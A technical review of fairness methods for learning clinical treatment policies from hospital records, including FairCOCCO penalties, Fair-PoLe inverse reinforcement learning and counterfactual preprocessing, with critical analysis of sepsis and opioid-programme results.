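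Training uses this trace as the penalty. For reporting, Liu and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value, given how much each variable varies, to get a score from 0 (fair) to 1. For two yes-or-no variables, the unconditional score is approximately the squared correlation, so the original 20-point gap scores only 0.04 and a 4-point gap scores 0.0016.

Liu and colleagues set σ to the median distance between pairs of records, which can be 0 for an attribute such as sex. If 56% of the records are from men, slightly more than half of all pairs are of the same sex, so the median distance is 0 and the kernel formula divides by zero. A program needs a fallback value of σ for such attributes.

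### Cost and batch size

Inverting an N × N matrix takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the number of records makes the calculation take eight times as long. Liu's sepsis cohort has about 250,000 rows, so each matrix would have more than 60 billion entries.

Liu and colleagues reduce the computing time to r²N by approximating each table with a simpler one of rank r. They reduce it further by calculating the penalty on *mini-batches*, the small random subsets of data on which neural networks usually train, with 64, 128 or 256 records each. In their tests on two standard datasets, about income and credit, the score became stable only with batches larger than 256, so the penalty may have been quite noisy during training.

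Conditioning on an outcome makes this worse. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* that it splits the data, so a mini-batch is often too small for a reliable estimate. A batch of 64 sepsis rows might include 28 from women. If a quarter of those had a particular outcome, the comparison for that outcome would include only seven rows from women.

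Pogodin and colleagues' alternative, CIRCE, uses a separate sample to learn how the sensitive attribute depends on the outcome before training, so this difficult step isn't repeated in each mini-batch. Training then only has to make the model's output independent of the part of the attribute that the outcome doesn't explain. They also warn that rescaled kernel measures, the family to which FairCOCCO belongs, are less stable as mini-batch penalties.

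The CIRCE experiments didn't test FairCOCCO itself. CIRCE and the two methods it was compared with performed about equally well when every variable was a single number, and CIRCE did better on more complicated data. The sepsis outcome is a single number, so a larger batch might be enough. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) notes that the kind of regression CIRCE uses is unavoidably biased, so CIRCE has errors of its own.

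### Protecting several attributes at once

A policy can be fair by sex and fair by ethnicity but still treat some combinations of the two unfairly. Computer scientists call this *fairness gerrymandering*. The table gives an example with four groups of equal size.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients treated | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Black patients treated | 60% | 40% | 50% |
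| All patients treated | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate penalties on sex and ethnicity would both be zero here, even though Black women get the drug 20 percentage points less often than White women. FairCOCCO treats each patient's attributes as one list, such as (sex, ethnicity, age), and the kernel compares whole lists. If treatment is independent of the list, it is also independent of each attribute and every combination of them. The method needs only one λ and doesn't require cutting age into bands. The attributes need similar scales, because a forty-year difference in age would otherwise outweigh a difference of 1 in the code for sex.

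Liu and colleagues tested joint protection on several non-medical datasets. They compared FairCOCCO with two earlier methods, FACL and FARMI, using a separate penalty for each attribute in both earlier methods. FACL penalises the highest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce. FARMI penalises mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

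Protecting age, sex and race jointly barely reduced accuracy in predicting income from US census data. FairCOCCO cut the joint score from 0.18 to 0.02, and accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.94. FACL and FARMI left joint scores of 0.10 and 0.15, with lower accuracy than FairCOCCO. In predicting crime rates in US communities, FairCOCCO cut the joint score from 0.27 to 0.11, but the squared error almost tripled, from 0.22 to 0.63. The other two methods had slightly larger errors than FairCOCCO and worse joint scores. In predicting students' grades, FairCOCCO reduced the joint score only from 0.16 to 0.14.

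Lee and colleagues also put all the attributes into one list, but they penalise *distance covariance*, which takes time proportional to N² to calculate instead of N³. When they used data on criminal defendants and protected only a two-way split between white and non-white defendants, differences remained between men and women and among the non-white groups.

Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared fairness methods for predicting deaths in intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV. They found that results for one attribute at a time could hide differences in error rates between combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, including some of the larger ones. Nobody seems to have tested joint protection on a treatment policy, though.

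### Choosing λ

λ is the price of unfairness in units of loss, so its meaning depends on the loss and on the measure of dependence. In the worked example, limiting the gap to 4 points takes a λ of 1 with squared error and about 2 with log loss. A λ that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide for another.

To get a starting value for λ, Lee and colleagues suggest training a model without the penalty and dividing its loss by the value the penalty would have had. They then train with several values of λ and compare fairness and accuracy on held-out data. In their data on criminal defendants, a λ of 10 cut a measure of the difference between groups' predictions from 0.194 to 0.050, while the prediction error rose only from 0.2152 to 0.2169. Increasing λ to 80 cut the difference further, to 0.021, but raised the error to 0.2239.

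With a very large λ, a model may make the same prediction for everyone. This satisfies demographic parity, but a sepsis policy that gave every patient the same chance of a vasopressor would be dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that, in one test of equalised odds, raising λ to 2 reduced the DEO to 0.00 but lowered accuracy from 78% to 61%.

Statistical tests don't settle the choice of λ. Liu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.90 in the same test and wrongly concluded that there was a 90% chance that the predictions were fair. The p-value means that if the predictions were fair, chance alone would produce a score at least this high 90% of the time. A small sample can also give a high p-value when the predictions are unfair. Lee and colleagues point out that in large samples even trivial differences become statistically significant, which could lead a team to set λ too high.

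Accuracy alone can't determine the penalty weight λ. Liu and colleagues chose among values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of training. If the records contain an unfair gap, the held-out decisions contain it too, so a team that looked only at accuracy would tend to choose 0.

A more transparent option is to limit the gap itself. *FairITR* (2026), which learns treatment rules that maximise benefit instead of copying clinicians, caps the disparity in treatment at a stated tolerance τ. A hospital ethics committee could debate whether a gap of 4 points is acceptable, but would have little basis for choosing between a λ of 1 and a λ of 2.

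### The sepsis experiment

Liu and colleagues tested penalised cloning on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The state for each four-hour window had 45 features, including sex. They reduced the usual 25 dose combinations to a binary action, which was 1 if the patient got any fluid or vasopressor in the window and 0 otherwise. They used the per-step score described earlier, which depends on how SOFA and lactate change by the next window, as the true outcome that equalised odds requires.

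The table shows the average and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy | DEO | FairCOCCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without a penalty | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| FACL | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| FARMI | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| FairCOCCO | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |

FairCOCCO has the lowest DEO, and its accuracy is within the spread of the unpenalised network's. FACL has the same accuracy and a DEO only two points higher. The last column is a less useful comparison because only FairCOCCO was trained on that measure. The unpenalised network had a DEO of only 5 points, so there was little to correct.

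Liu and colleagues conclude that FairCOCCO "successfully reduced any bias contained in expert demonstrations". The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, partly because it is unclear what the DEO measures. The DEO compares men and women among cases where Y equals 1, but the sepsis outcome is a continuous score, and they don't explain how they converted it to a binary one.

The cut-off could matter a lot. A patient whose SOFA score and lactate both stay constant, with SOFA above 0, scores −0.025. This value is probably common, because researchers often carry the last lactate result forward until the next test. All these windows would count as bad outcomes with a cut-off at 0 but as good ones with a cut-off at −0.05.

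Another possibility is that Y in the DEO was the clinicians' action. In the paper's other experiments, Y is the label that the network learns to predict, and in cloning that label is the action. The DEO would then compare, among patients whom clinicians treated, how often the policy treats men and women. A policy that copied prejudiced clinicians perfectly would have a DEO of 0, even if they had treated 60% of men and 40% of women.

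If Y was the later change in the patient's condition, the DEO could miss undertreatment, because the treatment itself affects that change.

The binary action hides differences in dose. A woman who got 200 mL of fluid and a man who got two litres and a vasopressor both count as treated. The accuracy is also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report how often clinicians gave any treatment. If they did so in 80% of windows, a policy that always treated would have an accuracy of 0.80 and a DEO of 0.

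Accuracy here measures agreement with the clinicians, not quality of care. If some of their decisions were unfair, a fair policy must sometimes disagree with them. Liu and colleagues didn't estimate how patients would fare under any of the four policies.

The experiment treats each four-hour window as a separate example, so the penalty can't detect harm from undertreatment in earlier windows. Liu's dissertation proposes another method, Fair-PoLe, which applies the penalty to the value of the whole course of treatment.

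### Clinical studies of related methods

No later study seems to have repeated the sepsis experiment or used a dependence penalty on another cloned treatment policy. Newer penalties exist, such as the one in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which compares the distributions of a model's predictions for different groups. Clinical researchers have mostly tested fairness methods on predictions or combined them with reinforcement learning.

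Prediction avoids some of the difficulties of the sepsis experiment. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, trained models to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients, aiming for equalised odds across ethnic groups. Whether a patient has COVID-19 doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so the true outcome is a sound basis for comparing the groups.

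One group of researchers adjusted the reward in a reinforcement learning program instead of adding a penalty. In one of their tests, which predicted the discharge status of intensive care patients, the adjustment reduced the standard deviation of true positive rates across ethnic groups from 0.052 to 0.032. An ordinary neural network that gave more weight to records from smaller groups also reached 0.032, and it ranked patients slightly better. This is a reason to try simple reweighting before a more complicated method.

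In the MIMIC-IV study of deaths, Al Noman and Hashem found that the same fairness method could look quite different depending on whether they measured accuracy, the share of deaths it identified or the share of false alarms. The sepsis experiment reports a DEO but no false positive rates, so it doesn't show whether the penalty led to more unnecessary treatment for either sex.

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) learns a policy that chooses among nine interventions for patients in a US public insurance programme. It uses behavioural cloning only for comparison. Its method estimates the risk of harm and sets safety limits for each group, to try to either give every group a safe option equally often or keep harm within a bound.

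A better test of penalised cloning for sepsis would need only small changes to the original experiment. The conditional penalty works with any variable, so a team could replace Y with the patient's SOFA score at the start of each window, before the treatment decision. The penalty would then discourage differences in treatment between equally ill men and women. The team could also keep the 25 dose combinations and report each sex's treatment rates as well as the gap.

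## Constraining the value of the whole course of treatment

Liu designed Fair-PoLe (from "fair policy learning") to catch the delayed harm that a penalty on single decisions misses. It penalises differences between groups in the value of the whole stay. Hospital records don't contain the reward needed to calculate this value, so Fair-PoLe infers one from the clinicians' decisions, which makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It needs only logged data, and it skips the slowest step of older methods, which is solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward they try.

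### How Fair-PoLe works

A neural network gives a number, Q(s, a), for each of the 25 dose combinations in state s. This *Q-value* stands for the expected discounted sum of rewards if the patient gets action a now and the policy chooses every later action. The policy is a *softmax* of the Q-values, with the sum running over all 25 actions:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but every action has some chance. The logarithm of the same sum is the *soft value* of the state, a smooth version of the highest Q-value:

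V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Under the *soft Bellman equation*, an action's Q-value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, averaged over the states that could follow. Liu rearranges this equation to get an *implied reward*:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Suppose there are only two actions, and the network assigns 1.0 to giving a vasopressor and 0.6 to withholding it in the septic woman's current state. The policy then gives her the drug with 60% probability. If the next state has a soft value of 1.2 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward for giving the drug is 1.0 − 0.9 × 1.2, or −0.08.

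A patient's *return*, J, is the discounted sum of these implied rewards over the states and actions in the patient's own record. Training minimises

L(θ) + λ · D(J, sex | mortality)

where L(θ) is the usual cloning loss and D is FairCOCCO, the kernel measure of dependence, now applied to returns instead of actions. Mortality means death within 90 days, so the penalty enforces the policy-level version of equalised odds.

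The implied reward contains an average over possible next states, whose probabilities are unknown. Liu tries two ways to estimate this average. One trains a second network to predict the next state and averages the soft values of three states sampled from it. The other uses the next state the patient actually reached, which avoids relying on a model that may be inaccurate, but a single state gives a noisy estimate of the average.

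With sampled states, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the second network on recorded triples of state, action and next state.
2. Draw a small batch of patients, each with a complete record, sex and 90-day outcome.
3. For each four-hour window, sample next states and average their soft values.
4. Calculate the implied rewards and each patient's return.
5. Calculate the penalty from the returns, sexes and outcomes.
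6. Adjust the Q-values to lower the cloning loss plus the penalty, and go back to step 2 until training converges.

The version with observed states leaves out step 1 and takes the next state from the record in step 3.

Liu argues that the penalty also makes the Q-values consistent with the soft Bellman equation, which plain cloning ignores. But the implied reward is whatever remains after the subtraction, so any Q-values satisfy the equation.

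### Results on sepsis patients

Liu tested Fair-PoLe on the 19,585 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with all 25 actions and sex as the sensitive attribute, though an appendix to the dissertation names age as the only sensitive attribute. Liu used 60% of the patients for training and split the rest equally between tuning and testing. The discount factor was 0.9.

The comparison included plain cloning, cloning that also keeps the implied rewards small, and a version of Fair-PoLe that penalises single actions. The table gives the results over ten runs. Accuracy is the action match, and a lower unfairness score is better.

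| Method | Accuracy (%) | Unfairness (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 84.18 ± 1.62 | 2.97 ± 2.12 |
| Cloning with small implied rewards | 85.33 ± 1.93 | 3.12 ± 4.99 |
| Fair-PoLe, single actions | 81.28 ± 1.70 | 3.23 ± 2.57 |
| Fair-PoLe, whole stay, three sampled states | 78.07 ± 1.93 | 2.76 ± 2.18 |
| Fair-PoLe, whole stay, observed next state | 79.44 ± 1.95 | 2.65 ± 1.69 |

Liu takes the table as evidence that fairness should be judged over the whole stay. The two whole-stay versions have the lowest unfairness and the single-action version has the highest, which Liu connects to earlier warnings about fairness rules that ignore delayed effects. The score is better with observed next states, and Liu attributes this to those states coming from the true dynamics. Liu concludes that Fair-PoLe has the potential to learn fair policies in complex real settings.

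The differences in unfairness are too small to support this reading. Liu doesn't define the ± figures, but they are probably standard deviations over the ten runs. If so, the best version of Fair-PoLe improves on plain cloning by 0.32, with a standard error of √((2.12² + 1.69²)/10), or 0.86. That gain is only about 0.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the loss of accuracy is 4.74 points with a standard error of 0.80, or about 6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

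The comparison between whole stays and single actions is hardly stronger, since the difference of 0.58 is about 0.6 standard errors. The gain of 0.32 over plain cloning would take nearly 300 runs of each method to reach two standard errors. If the ± figures are already standard errors, that gain is only 0.1 standard errors. Comparing the methods on the same ten splits of the data might be more precise, but the dissertation doesn't report individual runs.

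The accuracy of 84% on 25 actions may also be much less impressive than it looks. The state includes the patient's fluid intake over four hours, and half of the action is the fluid dose in a four-hour window. If both cover the same window, the network's input already contains the fluid dose it has to predict.

### Changing the score without changing treatment

Fair-PoLe can lower its penalty without changing anyone's treatment, a deeper problem that more runs wouldn't solve. The argument below builds on a known result about inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't come from Liu or another published source.

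For any trained network, we can add the same number φ(s) to the Q-values of all 25 actions in state s, and φ(s) can differ between states.

1. The policy stays the same. Every exp Q(s, a) is multiplied by exp φ(s), which cancels in the softmax. The cloning loss therefore stays the same too.
2. The soft value V(s) rises by φ(s), because the common factor comes out of the logarithm.
3. The implied reward changes by φ(s) − γ E[φ(s′)].
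4. With observed next states, the first window adds φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) to the patient's return, the second adds γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂), and so on. The middle terms cancel. After n windows, the return has changed by φ(s₀) − γⁿφ(sₙ).

The first three steps are well established. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that such an offset leaves the policy and its fit to the data unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add that every reward that produces the same policy has this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for processes with a fixed number of steps. The effect on returns also agrees with *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the offset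 leaves returns from a starting state unchanged only if it is zero in that state.

Let φ be a constant c for women and 0 for men. Fair-PoLe can use this φ because the state includes sex. With γ = 0.9 and 13 windows, each woman's return changes by (1 − 0.9¹³)c, or about 0.75c. If the program treats the value after the last window as zero, the return changes by c.

Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor to 60% of men and 40% of women in every window, and a clone copies these rates exactly. The simplest Q-values that produce these rates are the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.51 for the more common choice and −0.92 for the less common one. The second row of the table adds 2 to all the women's Q-values.

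| Q-values | Men treated | Women treated | Men's average return | Women's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of the probabilities | 60% | 40% | −5.02 | −5.02 |
| The same, plus 2 for women | 60% | 40% | −5.02 | −3.53 |

A network that started with the second set of Q-values could remove the gap in returns by moving to the first set. The penalty would fall, the cloning loss wouldn't change, and women would still get the drug 20 percentage points less often than men.

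Adding 2 to the women's Q-values amounts to giving every woman an extra reward of 0.2 in each window, whatever her treatment. We can't tell from the clinicians' choices whether such a bonus exists, because no choice affects it. Economists have a similar difficulty inferring from people's choices whether one person is better off than another.

A single constant can't remove every kind of dependence. It changes the return by 0.41c for a stay of five windows and 0.88c for a stay of twenty. The gap between men and women may also differ between patients who lived and patients who died. But φ can depend on the whole state, so the network can adjust returns much more flexibly. For example, it could add a large offset based on body temperature. If temperature were unrelated to sex, the added variation would be much larger than the differences between men's and women's returns and would weaken the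 measured dependence.

Leaving sex out of the state wouldn't solve the problem either, since the offset could depend on body weight or another proxy.

Liu recognises that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and suggests replacing FairCOCCO with ordinary covariance because a convex penalty would give a unique solution. But the theorem behind this concerns penalties on the policy, such as one that favours randomness. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these penalties make the best policy unique for a given reward, but more than one reward can still explain the same policy. Covariance would also be even easier than FairCOCCO to satisfy with an offset, because a constant for each sex is enough to remove an average gap.

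The experiment doesn't show how far training used this freedom. A pure offset would have left accuracy at 84%, so the drop to 79% means the penalty also changed the policy or made it harder to train. The offset still makes the unfairness scores hard to compare, because each method's score uses its own implied reward. Plain cloning's loss doesn't fix the offset, so its score of 2.97 depends partly on accidents such as the network's starting values.

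The Fair-PoLe code is public, so a team could test the effect directly by keeping the plain clone's policy unchanged and searching for the offset for women that gives the lowest unfairness score. If the score fell to 2.65, the clone would match the best version of Fair-PoLe without losing any accuracy.

### What the implied return measures

In the first row of the table above, men and women have equal average returns even though the clone treats them differently. This happens because each Q-value equals log π(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the return gives

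J = log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + … + V(s₀) − γⁿV(sₙ)

An offset can change only the V terms. The rest measures how well the policy predicts the clinicians' decisions. It is high when a patient's doctors did what the policy predicted and low when the treatment was unusual. It contains no direct information about whether the treatment helped.

In the example, women's treatment is just as predictable as men's, because a 40% chance of treatment is a 60% chance of no treatment. If the decisions in different windows are independent, the returns have the same distribution for both sexes, and a demographic parity penalty would be zero. If clinicians had instead treated 50% of the women, the treatment gap would halve, but the women's average return would fall to −5.17 and the penalty would rise.

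The returns also reflect past care instead of the learned policy. Liu defines a policy's value as the expected return under that policy, but estimates it by adding up implied rewards over recorded stays, in which clinicians chose every action and influenced every later state. A learned policy could therefore cause more shock among women without those cases appearing in the returns.

The offset also affects attempts to use the implied rewards to explain what clinicians care about. Liu fitted a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to the implied rewards, and reported that lactate and SOFA dominate when patients get the highest doses. Of the two, only SOFA is among the ten features with the heaviest weights in the linear regression for those doses. An offset that rises with lactate would make lactate look more important without changing any treatment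 probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lists interpreting the reward among the tasks that require recovering it exactly.

### Possible repairs

The most direct repair is to set the reward externally, for example at 100 for survival and 0 for death, so that the network can't change a patient's return by adding an offset. But if the returns still come from recorded stays, neither the reward nor the stays depend on the learned policy, so the penalty is a constant that training can't lower.

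A team must therefore also estimate the returns that patients would have under the learned policy. This second change isn't enough alone, because returns estimated with an implied reward would still shift by φ(s₀). Making both changes removes the offset, but it requires the team to estimate from the log what would have happened under a new policy.

Some clinical researchers already report such estimates by group. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of each policy from logged data, with 95% confidence intervals, and test for differences between subgroups. Their fairer policy had a value comparable to a behavioural clone's. A similar test would have shown more clearly whether Fair-PoLe's small gain was real.

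Another approach keeps the inferred reward but adds a *normalisation*, a rule that picks one reward from all those that fit. Van der Laan and colleagues describe a common rule, which fixes the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. An offset can then no longer be added, but the choice of reference action determines which group seems better off. The next table shows the average reward for a single decision at the same treatment rates of 60% and 40%.

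| Rule | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment is worth 0 | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| Treatment is worth 0 | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| The soft value is 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The same decisions favour men under the first rule, women under the second and neither under the third. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a least-squares rule to choose one reward. This rule is mathematically convenient, but it gives no medical reason to think the chosen reward compares men and women correctly.

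A better-grounded rule would base the comparison between groups on patients' outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical outcome data to normalise medical rewards relative to standard care. The average reward in each state would then equal the average outcome of patients who were in that state. The comparison would still require outcomes that mean the same for both sexes.

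A team could also avoid choosing a normalisation by comparing two policies for the same patient. The same paper proves that the offset cancels out of the difference in value between two policies from the same starting state. The penalty could then apply to how much more each patient gains from the learned policy than from the clinicians' care, so that this extra gain had to be equal for men and women.

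That would fix the offset but leave any prejudice in the inferred reward, which in the example treats the drug as harmful to women. Raising women's treatment rate from 40% to 60% would lower their estimated value by 0.08 per window, even if the drug saved lives.

The comparison between the sexes would remain arbitrary even with more varied data. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing agents with different discount rates, or in environments with different transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. But a patient's recorded sex doesn't normally change during a stay, so no decision moves a patient from the women's states to the men's, and each sex could still have its own constant.

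### Fairness in newer inverse reinforcement learning

No later paper seems to have put a fairness constraint on inverse reinforcement learning for clinical sequences. The closest recent methods mostly avoid the offset problem, but only by measuring something other than an inferred return or by answering a different question.

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer how much an expert cares about fairness. They use the example of a university admissions board with a reputation for fair decisions. Their reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness measures, such as

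R = w₁ · accuracy − w₂ · (gap in acceptance rates) − w₃ · (gap in equal opportunity)

where the weights are unknown. The program proposes weights, finds the classifier that maximises the resulting reward, and compares that classifier's accuracy and group rates with the expert's. A second classifier, trained to tell the two sets of figures apart, supplies new weights for the next round. When the figures are close enough, the program can use the weights to train a fair classifier on new data. In tests on income and housing data, the method recovered experts' preferences and transferred them to other datasets.

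An offset can't lower the unfairness, because the method calculates the gaps from actual decisions. But the method treats each case as a separate decision, with a discount factor of 0, so it can't account for delayed harm. It also learns whatever trade-off the expert made. If clinicians undertreated women, the method would tend to infer that they gave equal treatment little weight, and a policy trained with those weights would undertreat women too. The method suits a hospital that wants to spread the practice of a unit already known to be fair.

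Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise use inverse reinforcement learning to assess fairness, inferring from each agent's behaviour how much it values the welfare of others. Their method could help describe clinicians' attitudes, but it doesn't constrain a learned policy.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains an inferred reward. It trains reward models for language models on people's choices between two answers, and requires the reward model to match those choices about equally well for different demographic groups. The probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same offset to both doesn't change it. A clinical version could compare the inferred rewards for two treatments in the same state. This would show whether the reward favours a treatment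 more strongly for men than for women, but not whether men and women do equally well over a whole stay.

Reinforcement learning with a stated reward also avoids the offset. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) requires the returns of different groups to be within ε of each other, under rewards given as part of the problem. These rewards may differ by group, so whoever writes them has to decide openly how good results for different groups compare, whereas in Fair-PoLe that comparison depends on what the network learns.

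Cimpean and colleagues also start with a stated reward but treat fairness as a separate objective, so decision-makers can see several trade-offs between the two before choosing one. *FairITR* doesn't depend on an inferred reward either, but its rules choose a treatment based on a patient's characteristics at one point in time. They therefore can't account for the delayed harm that Liu designed Fair-PoLe to prevent.

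## Removing the influence of group membership from patient data

Researchers can change patient records before training so that the records no longer reveal a patient's group, then use an ordinary learning algorithm instead of adding a fairness penalty to the training. Deleting the sensitive attribute isn't enough, because proxies for it remain in the record. *Counterfactual preprocessing* goes further by estimating what each patient's record would have looked like in every group.

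Wang, Shi and colleagues developed a version of this preprocessing for sequences of decisions in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, and a 2026 paper extends it. Both papers use offline reinforcement learning with a stated reward. A team that wants to imitate clinicians' decisions can use the same preprocessing, but the last step would be to train the policy to match the clinicians' actions instead of maximizing a reward.

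### Estimating a patient's record in another group

The method starts from a causal model in which a patient's group never changes and can affect every state and reward. Each measurement also depends on the previous state, the previous treatment and a *noise term*, which stands for everything else that affected the patient at that moment. If the noise is *additive*, the model is

Sₜ = μ(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Z) + Uₜ

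where μ is the average next state for patients in group Z with that previous state and treatment, and Uₜ is the noise term. The same patient in another group would have a different Z but the same noise terms and the same past treatments.

Suppose a programme phones patients every week, asks them to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and then decides what kind of support to give. In the first week, group A reports an average of 6 and group B an average of 4. The method handles a woman in group B as follows:

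1. Recover her noise term. She reports 5, which is 1 point above her group's average, so her noise term is +1.
2. Compute her score in every group. In group A, the same noise term would have given 6 + 1 = 7.
3. Stack the scores. Her new state is the pair (7, 5), with group A's score first.
4. Do the same for the second week. Suppose that, after a call from a counsellor, the next score averages 1 + 0.7 times the last score in group A, and 0.5 + 0.6 times the last score in group B. Her expected score is 3.5 and she reports 4, so her noise term is +0.5. In group A she would have started from 7, which gives 1 + 4.9 + 0.5 = 6.4. Her new state is (6.4, 4).
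5. Average the rewards. If her reward was 4 but would have been 3 in group A, and 75% of patients belong to group A, her new reward is 3.25.
6. Learn a policy from the new states, the recorded treatments and the new rewards.

A man in group A who reports 7 in the first week also has a noise term of +1, so his pair is (7, 5) too. The policy can't distinguish him from the woman, so it must give both the same chance of each treatment. This makes the policy counterfactually fair, meaning that a patient's chance of each treatment doesn't depend on group.

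The program has to work through the weeks in order. If it put the woman's actual first score of 5 into group A's formula, it would get 5.0 for the second week instead of 6.4. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier methods for single decisions fail on sequences for this reason. A hospital using the policy would also have to store each patient's previous stack and know each new patient's group. Where the law restricts decisions based on sex or ethnicity, this makes preprocessing harder to use than a penalised clone, which needs the attribute only in training.

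Averaging the rewards in step 5 helps the program find the fair policy that does best for the whole population. The step isn't necessary for fairness, since any policy that uses only the stacked states is fair. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the rules governing patients' progress stay the same over time, the best fair policy needs only the current stack, not the patient's whole history. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore be used to find it.

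### Matching percentiles instead of averages

With additive noise, a change of group moves every first-week score by the same amount, which can produce scores that nobody in the new group reports. Suppose first-week scores are spread evenly from 2 to 10 in group A and from 2 to 6 in group B, so the averages are still 6 and 4. A patient in group A who reports 10 would have reported 8 in group B, where nobody reports more than 6.

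In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume only that each measurement rises with its own noise term. A patient would then be at the same percentile whichever group they belonged to. In the example, a score of 4.8 is at the 70th percentile of group B. The 70th percentile of group A is 7.6, so the patient's pair is (7.6, 4.8). The additive method would have given 6.8 for group A.

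In later weeks, the program finds the patient's percentile among people in the same group who had the same previous score and the same treatment. It then finds the score at that percentile among people in the other group who had the patient's *counterfactual* previous score and the same treatment. If the noise is additive, both methods give the same answer, and Zhang and colleagues proved that their assumption is strictly weaker than additive noise.

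The extra flexibility requires more computation. The main version of the method uses quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average, and fits it separately for 99 percentiles of each measurement. For a sepsis state with 45 features, that would be 4,455 regressions, although a neural network can learn all the percentiles of one feature together. Using fewer percentiles requires less computation but is less accurate. In one simulation with non-additive noise, changing the patient's group changed the policy's decision in 8.5% of cases with nine percentiles and 4.4% with 99.

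The assumption that patients keep their percentile is plausible if, for example, the noise term is the pain someone feels and the measurement is the pain they report. It fails if some hidden factor raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other. No patient appears in both groups, so a team can test the assumption only by making further assumptions. When Zhang and colleagues simulated violations in two settings, unfairness stayed at about 10% of decisions or less in one and increased only mildly in the other.

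### Results from an opioid safety programme

Both papers use data from PowerED, a 12-week telephone programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids, such as overdose or addiction. Each week, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose one of three types of call for each patient: an automated call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The aim was to reduce opioid misuse without using too much of the counsellors' time.

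The data cover 207 patients. The state consists of a weekly pain score and a score for how much pain interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score. Both teams studied education, ethnicity, sex and age one at a time, dividing patients into two groups for each.

They measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions in which a policy would choose a different call if the patient's group changed. Wang and colleagues found the following averages over ten runs:

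| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Attribute deleted | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Additive preprocessing | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that preprocessing greatly improved fair access to counsellors. This is true compared with a policy that uses the patient's sex, which would have changed 61% of its decisions if the patient's sex had been different. But deleting that attribute achieved most of the improvement, and they note that the program in the original trial had already left it out. Compared with deletion, preprocessing changed the unfairness score by only 0.01 to 0.05. The standard deviations across runs were about as large, and each run tested the policies on only about 41 patients.

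Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 runs and added their own method:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Attribute deleted | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive preprocessing | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Two older methods that treat each week separately scored between 0.14 and 0.20. Quantile mapping did best for education and ethnicity, and tied with the additive method for age. Deletion was fairest for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, in which case there was almost nothing to remove and the estimates only added errors.

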